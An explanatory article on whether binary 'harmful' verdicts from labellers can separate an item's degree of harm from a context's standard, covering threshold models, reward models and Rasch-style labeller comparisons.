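# Learning vague norm thresholds from binary human labels

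## How a yes/no verdict combines facts and a standard

Online platforms and companies that build AI systems employ labellers to answer questions such as "Is this text harmful?" with a yes or a no. Each answer, or verdict, depends on how harmful the text is (its degree, x) and how much harm the setting allows (the standard, t). A labeller answers yes when x is above t, which makes a higher t a more lenient standard. A verdict shows only whether x is above t, so the same "yes" can come from a very harmful text or a very strict labeller. Researchers who study norm thresholds ask whether enough verdicts of the right kind can reveal x and t separately.

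The example used throughout is invented. Someone posts a comment that mocks another user. When it appears on a general forum, 31% of labellers call it harmful, compared with 69% when it appears on a children's site. The children's site seems to have the stricter standard, though mockery may also do more harm to a child than to an adult.

Platforms differ in what they allow. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *FlexGuard* that X permits consensually produced adult content if it is properly labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content and require posts to be suitable for a general audience.

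### Vague words and moving standards

"Harmful" is vague in the philosophers' sense, meaning that it has borderline cases and nobody agrees on a sharp cut-off. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may remain unsettled even after counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more carefully will not settle whether he is tall. The mocking comment is also a borderline case, since a labeller can know exactly what it says and how its target took it, and still hesitate over whether to call it harmful.

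Many vague words also have standards that change with the setting. *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives* (2010) sets out a common analysis, in which an adjective like "large" is true of an object when the object's degree exceeds a standard that the context determines. The standard depends on a comparison class (a large mouse is a small mammal) and on the interests and expectations of the people talking. In an example from course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the coffee in Japan was expensive and the Pathfinder space mission was not, but it does not follow that the coffee cost more than the mission. Similarly, if labellers call a comment harmful on a children's site and call a threat acceptable on a forum for horror fiction, we cannot conclude that the comment is more harmful than the threat.

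Vagueness can remain even when everybody knows the setting. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) compares "tall" with "I". The reference of "I" changes from speaker to speaker, but context settles it completely, whereas "tall" stays open even in a known setting. Philosophers disagree over whether such a word has a hidden boundary that nobody can find or no boundary at all. Labellers in the example also disagree when the setting is known, with 31% still saying "acceptable" on the children's site.

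Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, distinguishes relative adjectives, such as "large", from absolute ones, such as "wet", for which any amount of water is enough. Some labellers may read "harmful" as an absolute adjective, meaning "does any harm at all", and they would then keep t near zero in every setting.

### The threshold account

Égré and Spector treat "Gloria is tall" as true when Gloria's height is at or above an unspecified threshold t. A hearer must therefore infer both the height and the threshold. She can narrow them down because she already has beliefs about how tall people tend to be and where speakers tend to draw the line. Anyone who studies verdicts on harm must likewise infer both the degree of harm and the threshold. They have many verdicts to learn from instead of one sentence, but start with much weaker beliefs.

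The threshold account puts this into a formula. A labeller who looks at an item forms an impression x + e, where e is noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. That standard deviation is the spread. The labeller says "harmful" when x + e exceeds t, which happens when e is larger than t − x. For normal noise the probability of that is

P("harmful") = Φ((x − t)/s),

where Φ is the normal cumulative curve: Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal population that lies below z. The quantity inside the brackets is the margin, m = (x − t)/s. It measures how far the item lies above the standard, in units of the spread.

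To get from a share of verdicts to a margin, one runs the curve backwards: m = Φ⁻¹(share).

| Share of "harmful" verdicts | Margin m |
|---|---|
| 2% | −2 |
| 16% | −1 |
| 31% | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | +0.5 |
| 84% | +1 |
| 98% | +2 |

So the mocking comment is half a spread below the forum's standard and half a spread above the children's site's standard. If x and s are the same in both places, the forum's t is one spread higher. A share of 0% or 100% has no finite margin and shows only that the item is far from the standard.

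The noise can come from the threshold instead of the labeller's impression of the item. Égré gets the same S-shaped curve for "tall" by letting the threshold vary, normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Labellers would then call a 182.5 cm man "tall" in 69% of judgments and a 177.5 cm man "tall" in 31%. The impression and the threshold can also both vary. If they vary independently, their variances add up to s², and the formula keeps its form.

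A tape measure gives x in centimetres for height, but no such instrument exists for harm. This difference matters a great deal because the curve for "tall" gives t and s in centimetres only if x is in centimetres.

### Reward models, and why x and t should come apart

A reward model takes a text and returns a single score, which should be high when people would judge the text good. Developers train it on human judgments and then use its scores to train another model, typically a chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which annotators compare two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer fine-tunes the language model to maximise the learned reward. Other developers use verdicts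 on single responses. *RLBFF* (2025) converts written feedback into yes/no judgments on one principle at a time and trains reward models on those. Unlike a comparison, a yes/no verdict requires the labeller to decide how bad a text must be to fail.

Verdicts enter training through a loss function, usually cross-entropy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains the version for comparisons. For a single verdict, the model assigns a probability to "harmful", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's answer. Over many verdicts on one item, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of "harmful" answers, which is 0.31 for the forum comment.

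The safety classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) has this design. It takes an instruction, a yes/no question and a piece of content, and converts its scores for the words "yes" and "no" into one number between 0 and 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. The classifier uses the logistic curve instead of Φ, but after rescaling the two curves are nearly identical. On the threshold account, such a score tracks the margin. A well-fitted model that gives the comment 0.31 has learned that the comment lies half a spread below the forum's standard, but may have learned nothing about how harmful the comment is.

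For a developer with one setting and one standard, margins may be enough, because the operator can become stricter by lowering the cut-off. Problems arise when verdicts come from several settings or the standard changes in a way that nobody can express in spreads. A margin of 0.5 on the forum need not mean the same amount of harm as a margin of 0.5 on the children's site. If a model is trained on equal numbers of verdicts on the mocking comment from the two sites, without information about the setting, it will learn a share of 50% and a margin of zero, which is correct for neither site.

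Ding and colleagues tested how well existing moderation models handle changes in strictness. Their annotators sorted prompts and responses into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict regime counts only benign items as safe, the moderate regime also counts the low tier as safe, and the loose regime adds the moderate tier. The models did much worse under some regimes than under others, even when the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each regime. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell by 19.2% between the strict and the loose regime.

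Part of that fall probably comes from the smaller share of items that count as unsafe under the loose regime. Half of the benchmark is benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so 50% of items count as unsafe under the strict regime and only 25% under the loose one. A moderator that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones under both regimes has an F1 of 0.90 under the strict regime and 0.82 under the loose one. Still, the result fits the worry that training on verdicts under one policy may not produce a usable scale of harm. The paper's own model, FlexGuard, outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 and lets the operator choose the cut-off.

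Knowing x would also make it easier to move to a new setting. A developer who opened a site for teenagers would need only a new t, not new verdicts on every kind of text. *Shieldstral* instead puts the strictness into the instruction, for example "flag borderline cases". But its developers pair strict wording with adversarial material and lenient wording with ordinary dialogue. A model can learn that association without ever seeing the same text judged under both standards.

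OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) comes closer to measuring x on its own. It uses a model to grade the harmfulness of responses on four levels, based on severity and likelihood, without showing the model the content policy.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared labellers from the group that a text targets with labellers from outside it. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders for content about Asians, and higher ones for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The paper calls these disagreements "missed harm" and "amplified harm", which treats them as errors about x, but they could equally be differences in t. Better information can settle a dispute about how much a remark hurts, but when people disagree about how much hurt to tolerate, somebody has to decide whose standard applies.

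### Identifiability, and how it differs from having enough data

Whether verdicts can ever separate x from t is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) lists over two dozen terms for varieties of this idea in econometrics. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) apply it to reward learning in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They ask whether an infinite, exhaustive set of human preferences would be enough to recover a reward function equivalent in behaviour to the true one, and they prove that the answer depends on how people are assumed to form those preferences.

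Having too little data is a separate problem. Suppose 100 labellers judge the comment on the forum. Their share of "harmful" verdicts will typically miss the true 31% by four or five percentage points, which leaves the margin uncertain by about ±0.13. With 10,000 labellers, the uncertainty shrinks to about ±0.013. More labels make the estimate of the margin more precise because the margin is identifiable. But they can't distinguish x = 1 and t = 1.5 from x = 4 and t = 4.5, since both pairs give a margin of −0.5 when s = 1.

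Small samples can hide a real effect, too. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared labellers who saw the post that a comment replied to with labellers who did not. Comments that everyone in one group found toxic and everyone in the other found harmless were rare. That is weak evidence against moderate shifts. With five labellers in each group, an item with true shares of 69% and 31% would show such a clean reversal only about one time in forty. More labellers would cure this. (A parent post may also change what the comment means, and so change x, in a way that a change of site need not.)

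*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the two problems separately for reward models and traces both to the labels, so a better fitting method solves neither. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives an example of the first problem, in which anonymous two-way votes determine the average preference on a question but not what the disagreement around it means. Conversely, a model can be provably identifiable and still not yield a usable estimate. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), on inferring what students know from their graded answers, reports exact recovery when researchers design the inputs but failure on observational data.

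### An assumption to test

The threshold account is an assumption about how labellers reach verdicts, and it may be wrong. It requires "harmful" to name a single scale. Égré notes that many vague words leave open which qualities count and how to weigh them. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Labellers who differ in this way are not comparing the same x with their thresholds.

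A developer can also test the account. In its simplest form, only t differs between the forum and the children's site, so every item's margin should rise by the same amount. The mocking comment's margin rises by one, so a crude joke that 16% of labellers call harmful on the forum should be called harmful by 50% on the children's site. If the spreads differ as well, the margins from the two sites should still fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. Items far from that line would show that something besides the standard and the spread has changed.

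*Judged in Company* (2026) ran a related check on five language models whose verdicts shift with the other items in the same batch. If the models apply different cut-offs to one underlying score, this shift, measured on the underlying scale, should be the same size at every cut-off. For harm, the largest shift was 1.4 to 2.8 times the smallest. For grading, this ratio was below 1.2 in four of the five models. The simplest version of the account therefore fails for harm, at least in these models, although according to the paper, unequal variances or non-normal scores would produce the same pattern. A richer version can allow for unequal variances. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses a normal threshold formula but gives each response its own spread.

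*The Language of Generalization* (2016) tested how people judge thirty generic sentences, which are generalisations like "dogs bark". A model with one fixed threshold and a proportion of random answers could produce only three kinds of judgment (true, false or neither), but people's endorsements formed a continuum. This counts against the idea that people apply a single sharp standard in all contexts and occasionally slip. A standard that shifts with the setting, with normal noise around it, can produce the continuum.

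## What verdicts alone cannot determine

Suppose the threshold account is right and a developer has unlimited labels. She can learn the exact share of "harmful" verdicts on every item in every setting, but she still can't solve for x, t and s, because they affect the shares only through the margin, (x − t)/s. If she changes the three numbers but keeps every margin the same, the predictions don't change, so verdicts can't rule out the change.

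### No zero and no unit

Adding the same number k to every item's degree and to every context's standard doesn't change the margin, because k cancels in ((x + k) − (t + k))/s. *Clustering Longitudinal Ordinal Data via Finite Mixture of Matrix-Variate Distributions* (2024) points out that, with a standard deviation of 1, a normal variable with mean 1.5 cut at 1.5 produces the same yes/no answers as one with mean 0 cut at 0.

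A scale of harm built from verdicts therefore has no natural zero, so percentage changes in harm are meaningless. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) compares this with temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. Likewise, if a platform inferred harm from verdicts alone and announced a 40% fall in average harm, that percentage would depend on where it had chosen to set zero.

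The unit is just as arbitrary. Multiplying x, t and s by the same positive number b leaves the margin unchanged, because (bx − bt)/(bs) = (x − t)/s. The forum comment could have x = 1, t = 1.5 and s = 1, or x = 2, t = 3 and s = 2, and 31% of labellers would call it harmful either way. Verdicts alone therefore cannot distinguish large differences in harm judged with a lot of noise from small differences judged with little.

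Researchers usually deal with this by setting s = 1. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) explains that fixing the mean and standard deviation of the noise at 0 and 1 doesn't affect the model's predicted probabilities, but the underlying coefficients depend on the choice. So if a developer sets s = 1 and finds that the forum's standard is one unit higher, she knows that it is one spread higher but not how much harm a spread is.

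Asking for comparisons instead of verdicts would not help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that the same shift and rescaling leave every preference between two responses unchanged, at least when the scores are normally distributed.

If each item has its own spread, verdicts alone may not show which item is more harmful. For example, a blunt insult might be one unit above the forum's standard, with a spread of 1, and a coded slur two units above it, with a spread of 4 because many labellers miss the reference. Their margins (distance divided by spread) are 1 and 0.5, so 84% of labellers call the insult harmful but only 69% call the slur harmful. A developer who assumes equal spreads will fit these verdicts perfectly but wrongly rank the insult as more harmful.

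*Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes the same confusion in comparisons, which can be hard either because the two options are close in value or because the difference is easy to miss. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of their response curves, which corresponds to 1/s, varied sixfold. A single answer contained almost no information about the size of the gap between the bars, but response times contained some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. An annotation platform could record such times, though people may also answer slowly for other reasons.

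### Why noise helps

If labellers made no errors, we could learn even less from their verdicts. A noise-free labeller says "harmful" exactly when the degree x is greater than the standard t. Applying any increasing function g to every degree and standard changes no verdicts, because g(x) is greater than g(t) exactly when x is greater than t.

For example, if three items have degrees of harm 1, 2 and 3 and the standard is 2.5, only the third item is harmful. Cubing every number changes the degrees to 1, 8 and 27 and the standard to about 15.6. The third item is still the only harmful one, but the gaps between neighbouring items, which were equal, are now 7 and 19. Verdicts can therefore reveal at most the items' order, and verdicts under a single standard reveal only part of it, because they sort the items into two groups. Ordering the items within a group requires verdicts under other standards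 that fall between them.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) uses noise-free quality labels with an unknown threshold. Its method pairs accepted samples with rejected ones. In each pair, the accepted sample must score higher whatever the threshold is, so the method works without the threshold's value. It can recover more than an order because the researchers assume a formula for the score and need only its parameters.

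Knowing only how outcomes rank is often not enough to choose an action. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble on equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a person who compares the three outcomes without error ranks them the same way in both cases. A moderation team has the same difficulty when it must decide whether it is worse to wrongly allow one grave post or five mild ones.

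Noise in the labels can reveal how far items are from the threshold. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can be more informative than noiseless ones if people err less often as the gap in value grows, because the error rate then reveals the size of the gap. The same is true of verdicts. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, items that 50%, 69% and 84% of labellers call harmful are 0, 0.5 and 1 above the threshold, so they are equally spaced.

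That calculation depends on the noise being normal. Gao insists that choosing a noise family is a substantive assumption, unlike choosing the zero and unit within it. Under Cauchy noise, which has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails, the same three shares would put the items at 0, 0.68 and 1.82, making the upper gap 1.7 times the lower one. No number of verdicts from a single context can show which curve is right, because any smooth, increasing curve F reproduces every share exactly if x − t is set to F⁻¹(share). Unless the noise distribution is known, even noisy verdicts in one context give only the order of the items.

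### Two readings of the mocking comment

An item's degree of harm, x, may depend on the context, though we have treated it as the same everywhere so far. Mockery, for example, may hurt a child more than an adult. If so, a developer can add one constant to the standard and all the degrees of harm on the forum, and a different constant to those on the children's site. The constant cancels within each site, as k did before, so the verdicts don't change.

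With s = 1, this gives at least three ways to explain the verdicts on the mocking comment:

| Explanation | Forum: harm, standard | Children's site: harm, standard |
|---|---|---|
| The children's site is stricter | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Children are hurt more | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| Some of both | 0.75, 1.25 | 1.25, 0.75 |

Every row gives a margin of −0.5 on the forum and +0.5 on the children's site, and so predicts shares of 31% and 69%. The middle row is the top row with 0.5 subtracted from both numbers on the forum and 0.5 added to both on the children's site. Smaller shifts of the same kind give infinitely many rows in between, all with the same predicted shares.

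Verdicts on more items don't show whether the standard or the harm changed, even when the same people judge the same texts in both places. The crude joke's rise from 16% to 50% is also a gain of one spread. A stricter standard would explain both gains, but so would an audience to whom every remark does one more unit of harm. The check for parallel margins can show that something other than a uniform shift has happened, but if the margins pass, it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

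Test designers have struggled with this problem for decades. When two groups answer a set of questions differently, the groups may differ in ability, or some questions may work differently for one group (differential item functioning). Wallin and Huang (2026) show in *Differential Item Functioning* that a shift in a group's average ability can offset changes in all the questions, leaving the distribution of answers the same.

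Their worked example has five questions, and it applies to harm if strictness replaces ability. Suppose that five remarks move from the forum to the children's site, and the standard stays the same. The first three do the same harm as before, the fourth does 0.6 more and the fifth does 0.8 more. The verdicts would be identical if the children's site were instead 0.8 stricter, and the first three remarks did 0.8 less harm there, the fourth did 0.2 less and the fifth did the same. Anyone who wrongly assumed that the fifth remark was equally harmful on both sites would reach this second account.

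In both accounts, the fourth remark gains 0.6 relative to the first three, so verdicts can still show that a change of site affects two remarks differently, but not which of them changed.

Once a developer has chosen a standard t for a context and a spread s common to all contexts, every degree x in that context follows from its margin m, since x = t + sm. With twenty contexts, verdicts therefore leave only twenty constants and one unit for her to choose. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) reports a similar limit for its testing model, in which only the shift between the two groups is undetermined, given at least three questions and unlimited respondents. If the developer may assume that harm is the same in every context, her twenty constants must all be equal, so she has only one to choose, but verdicts alone cannot confirm that assumption.

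### More labels, larger models and priors

A training procedure selects among explanations by how well they predict the labels. On the mocking comment, every row of the table above has the same average cross-entropy loss, about 0.62 on each site. Each label has the same probability under every row, so the losses are equal whether there are a hundred labels or ten million.

A larger model cannot predict the shares better, since the rows already predict them perfectly. It will still arrive at some pair of numbers if it is designed to produce them. Suppose a model stores a separate harm and standard for each site, with s = 1, and all four numbers start at 1. Only the difference between harm and standard affects the loss, so gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the two by equal and opposite amounts. The model ends up in the bottom row of the table, with harm of 0.75 on the forum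 and 1.25 on the children's site. This result follows entirely from the starting values and the equal step sizes, though a developer might mistake it for evidence that the truth lies halfway.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* reaches the same conclusion about comparisons. Any set of rewards can reproduce the observed choices exactly if the labellers are assumed to have suitable default tendencies. According to the paper, neither a prior, nor a larger neural network, nor more labels of the same kind can recover the true rewards by itself.

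A Bayesian analysis does produce estimates of the extra harm to children, d, and the extra strictness of the children's site, u, but these estimates depend on the prior. The verdicts establish only that d + u = 1. A developer who thinks that harm rarely depends on the audience might give d a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and u a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited labels, her best estimates are d = 0.04 and u = 0.96. A colleague who swaps the two priors gets d = 0.96 and u = 0.04 from the same labels. Neither can expect further verdicts to prove the other wrong. The labels also barely reduce the first developer's uncertainty about d, with the standard deviation falling from 0.20 to 0.196.

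*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when the data alone would not identify it. Using such a prior can be reasonable. If child psychologists had measured how much more mockery hurts children, their results would belong in the prior, but the information that separates d from u would then come from the psychologists. Without such evidence, researchers can follow *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) and report the whole set of values that fit the data, without placing a prior on the undetermined parameter. If children are never hurt less than adults and the children's site is never more lenient, that set runs from d = 0 to d = 1.

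A common rule for choosing among equivalent explanations can also introduce a prior unnoticed. The rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest or smallest changes to individual items. In Wallin and Huang's example, minimising the sum of the absolute changes recovers the original account because the median change is zero. For the comment and the joke, the rule attributes the whole rise to a stricter standard. It would wrongly do the same if nearly every remark hurt children more.

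A developer may also set one site's standard to zero for convenience. Gao warns that this choice, harmless by itself, becomes an assumption about harm if the developer then adds a penalty that pulls all degrees towards zero. If harm is the same on both sites and s = 1, the crude joke has a degree of −1 when the forum's standard is zero, and of 0 when the children's site's standard is zero. The penalty therefore pulls on the joke only under the first convention.

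### What verdicts do fix, and when that is enough

Gao's test is that a quantity can be identified only if it has the same value in every equivalent version of the model. The margin passes this test, and it can be recovered directly from verdicts when the noise curve is known. The distance between two items in the same context, measured in spreads, also passes. On the forum, for example, the comment is half a spread above the joke in every version. The order of items within a context passes if the items have equal spreads. The harm of the comment on the forum fails, and so does the ratio of its harm on the two sites. The difference between the two sites' standards, in spreads, passes only if harm is the same on both sites.

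Whether the failures matter depends on what the developer wants to do. Skalse and colleagues formally define an ambiguity in reward functions as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. Predicting further verdicts from the same labellers in the same contexts meets this condition, because the predictions depend only on margins.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a reward model on labels from people who choose the best of several responses to a prompt or reject them all. The rejection threshold may vary from prompt to prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a creative text that they would not accept in a factual answer. The model learns only the difference between a response's quality and the threshold for its prompt, and never estimates the threshold itself. The difference is enough because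 the method only has to judge each response against its own prompt's threshold. A system can generate responses in small batches and stop when one scores above zero. In Rho and Lee's experiments, this reduced the number of unacceptable responses that got through by 70%, compared with always returning the best of a fixed number.

The ambiguity matters when the developer wants to change either the standard or the level of harm and keep the other fixed. Suppose the operator of the children's site tells its labellers to apply the forum's standard. If the site had been stricter than the forum, its standard rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the share of "harmful" verdicts on the comment falls from 69% to 31%. If the two sites already had the same standard and the comment hurts children more, the share stays at 69%. The old verdicts fit both explanations equally well. Collecting new verdicts under the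 changed instruction could distinguish them, provided that the labellers actually adopt the forum's standard.

Reward learning has more drastic cases. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Adding two points to every step changes no preference between stretches of behaviour of equal length. But the agent now gains a point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues find a similar problem when a reward function learned in one environment is used in another. They prove that, for many kinds of data, the learned function is practically unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not apply directly to verdicts on texts.

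A developer can remove an ambiguity only with information that would change under the shift or rescaling. The clearest example is a known position on the scale. *Multivariate Ordered Discrete Response Models with Lattice Structures* (2025) studies answers in several ordered categories and shows that, once the gaps between thresholds are identified, fixing one threshold at a known value determines all the others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two known thresholds are enough to identify the mean and spread of every response's score. Both results assume that the developer already knows the position of at least one threshold, and neither provides a way to find such a threshold.

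| Ambiguity | What it leaves open | Information that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one constant to every x and t | Where zero lies | The position of one item or one standard |
| Multiplying x, t and s by one positive number | The size of a unit | The spread, or the distance between two items or standards |
| Applying any increasing function to x and t, when verdicts have no noise | How far apart items are | Direct measurements of degree, or noisy verdicts with a known noise curve |
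| Adding a separate constant to x and t in each context | Whether a context has a stricter standard or a more vulnerable audience | In each context, the standard itself or the harm of one item; for comparing contexts, one item that does equal harm in all of them |

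## Several labellers and contexts judging the same items

Most annotation projects ask several people to judge the same item. If Ana calls a comment harmful and Ben calls it acceptable, they are judging the same degree of harm, x, so their disagreement must come from their standards or from noise. The noise averages out over many shared comments, so shared items can reveal how far apart two labellers' standards are. They reveal less about how standards differ between two contexts, because x may differ too. For example, the same comment may do more harm on a children's site than on a general forum.

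### The Rasch model

The usual tool for comparing labellers is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for tests. In a test, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For verdicts on harm, the model becomes

log-odds of "harmful" = ln(p/(1 − p)) = x − t,

where p is the probability that a particular labeller says "harmful" and t is that labeller's own standard. Statisticians call the unit a logit. A share of 31% is −0.8 logits and a share of 69% is +0.8, so near the middle of the curve one spread is worth about 1.6 logits. The model uses the logistic curve in place of Φ and gives every labeller the same spread.

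Ana normally judges a comment only once, so nobody can observe her personal share of "harmful" verdicts on it. The Rasch model avoids this difficulty through a cancellation. Ana's odds of saying "harmful" are e^(x − t_A) and Ben's are e^(x − t_B). If they answer independently, then on any comment

(chance that only Ana says "harmful") / (chance that only Ben does) = e^(x − t_A) / e^(x − t_B) = e^(t_B − t_A).

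The degree x cancels, so it doesn't matter how harmful the shared comments are. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 1,000 comments, and 150 are called "harmful" only by Ana and 50 only by Ben. The natural logarithm of 150/50 is 1.1, so Ben's standard is 1.1 logits higher than Ana's, or about 0.7 spreads.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, call this property invariance. They explain that the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as a finding about the questions, the raters or the concept, and that analysts should not respond by switching to a more flexible model. A developer can check for invariance by splitting the shared comments into those that most other labellers call harmful and those that most call acceptable. If Ana differs from Ben only in having a lower standard, the ratio should be about 3 in both groups. If she is a noisier labeller, she will look stricter than Ben on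 the acceptable comments and more lenient on the harmful ones.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, fitted the model to yes/no labels from 857 American adults, who each judged whether the same 56 social media posts were hate speech. They assumed no correct answers, so they reinterpreted each person's "ability" as a tendency to say "hate", which is the standard t with its sign reversed.

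Many projects ask several questions about each item, or offer more than two answers. A many-facet Rasch model handles these by adding a term for each source of variation. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used one for ten questions per comment, such as whether it is insulting, dehumanises a group or calls for violence. (This is a different Kennedy from the linguist who wrote *Vagueness and Grammar*.) Their equation gives the log-odds that a labeller chooses answer k over the next milder answer:

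ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here θ is the comment's hate speech score, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the labeller's "severity", and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. The degree x is θ, and the standard t is the sum of the other three terms. So Ana has one standard for "insulting" and a higher one for "calls for genocide". The model assumes that the distance between these two standards is the same for Ana and Ben.

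The word "severity" is easy to misread. A higher α makes the more hateful answer less likely, so most people would call a "severe" rater in this equation lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol define severity correctly, but one of their captions calls a model whose threshold has risen a "stricter rater". *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which reuses the hate speech data, calls the same term leniency.

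### Which labellers can be compared

The standards of two labellers can be compared even if they judged none of the same items, provided that other labellers link them. If Ana shares items with Ben, and Ben shares other items with Chloe, the model can compare Ana with Chloe by adding the difference between Ana and Ben to the difference between Ben and Chloe. A design is connected when such chains link every pair of labellers, which makes all the differences between their standards identifiable. Comparisons through long chains are imprecise. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 spreads and the errors are independent, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.6 spreads.

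Suppose one team judges only comments from the forum and calls 31% of them harmful, while another team judges only comments from the children's site and calls 69% harmful. The teams share no items. The second team may be stricter, or its comments may be worse. Each team's scale has its own arbitrary zero, so more labels of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

A developer can compare two teams' standards using a single shared comment. If 100 people from each team judge it, and 31% of one team and 69% of the other call it harmful, the teams' standards differ by one spread, with a standard error of about 0.19. This estimate relies on the comment meaning the same thing to both teams. With several shared comments, a developer can check whether they all give about the same difference.

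Random assignment can replace shared items. If the developer randomly splits a set of comments between two teams, the average harm will be about the same in each half. A large difference in how often the teams judge comments harmful then reflects their standards. The random split justifies this conclusion, because giving one team the more harmful comments could produce the same verdicts.

Even a connected design cannot determine how strict the labellers are as a group, because the scale has no natural zero. Analysts commonly set the average labeller's standard to zero, which hides any strictness the labellers share. Close agreement does not rule out a shared bias. Kennedy and colleagues note that a comment can have highly reliable ratings because several raters agree on a biased assessment.

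### A scale for hate speech

Kennedy and colleagues designed their data collection so that labellers would be linked through both new comments and a common reference set. They took 50,070 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and recruited 11,143 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker labelled 20 new comments and six from the reference set. The researchers put the new comments into groups of four and assigned each group at random to four batches, so that four people would review each comment.

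The researchers also showed each worker comments from across the expected range, which in their theory runs from supportive speech through neutral remarks to calls for genocide. A worker who saw only vile comments might answer "yes" to everything, and we would learn only that her standard lay below all of them.

Four yes/no verdicts would give a comment a very rough score, since the share of "harmful" verdicts could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The ten questions give up to forty answers per comment. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, so estimation error accounts for about 6% of their variance if the model is right. The estimates of the labellers' standards were equally reliable.

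*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* analyses 44,813 annotation records, in which the score has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 2.31, and ranges from −8.21 to 6.30. If the 94% reliability holds for these records, a typical score is off by about 0.6 logits.

Most projects check label quality by measuring how often labellers agree. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters with very different standards ought to give different answers to the same comment, and that quality depends instead on whether each rater interprets the questions consistently. They used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove raters whose labels seemed poor. Some of these raters may have been careless, but someone who sincerely weighs the questions in an unusual way could also fit badly. Removing such people would make a single scale look more adequate than it is.

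The researchers then trained a language model to predict the ten answers from the text and the labeller's estimated standard, and converted the predictions into a score. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw Toxicity, an existing classifier. So a model can learn to predict a comment's position separately from the labeller's standard, at least relative to this pool of labellers. The equation has no term for the setting, though, so it can't show whether the same comment would count as worse on a children's site.

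### When the context changes

A developer can add the setting to the model as a further term, by having labellers judge the same items on behalf of both the forum and the children's site. If the children's site only has a different standard, every item's margin should change by the same amount. Here are three invented items, the first of them the mocking comment:

| Item | Forum | Children's site | Margins | Shift |
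|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking comment | 31% | 69% | −0.5 to +0.5 | 1 |
| Swearing at a referee | 50% | 84% | 0 to +1 | 1 |
| Sarcastic remark about a politician | 50% | 50% | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The first two items are consistent with a standard one spread lower on the children's site. Their shares rise by 38 and 34 percentage points. The test concerns margins, not percentages, so an item that went from 84% to 98% would also pass, with a rise of only 14 points.

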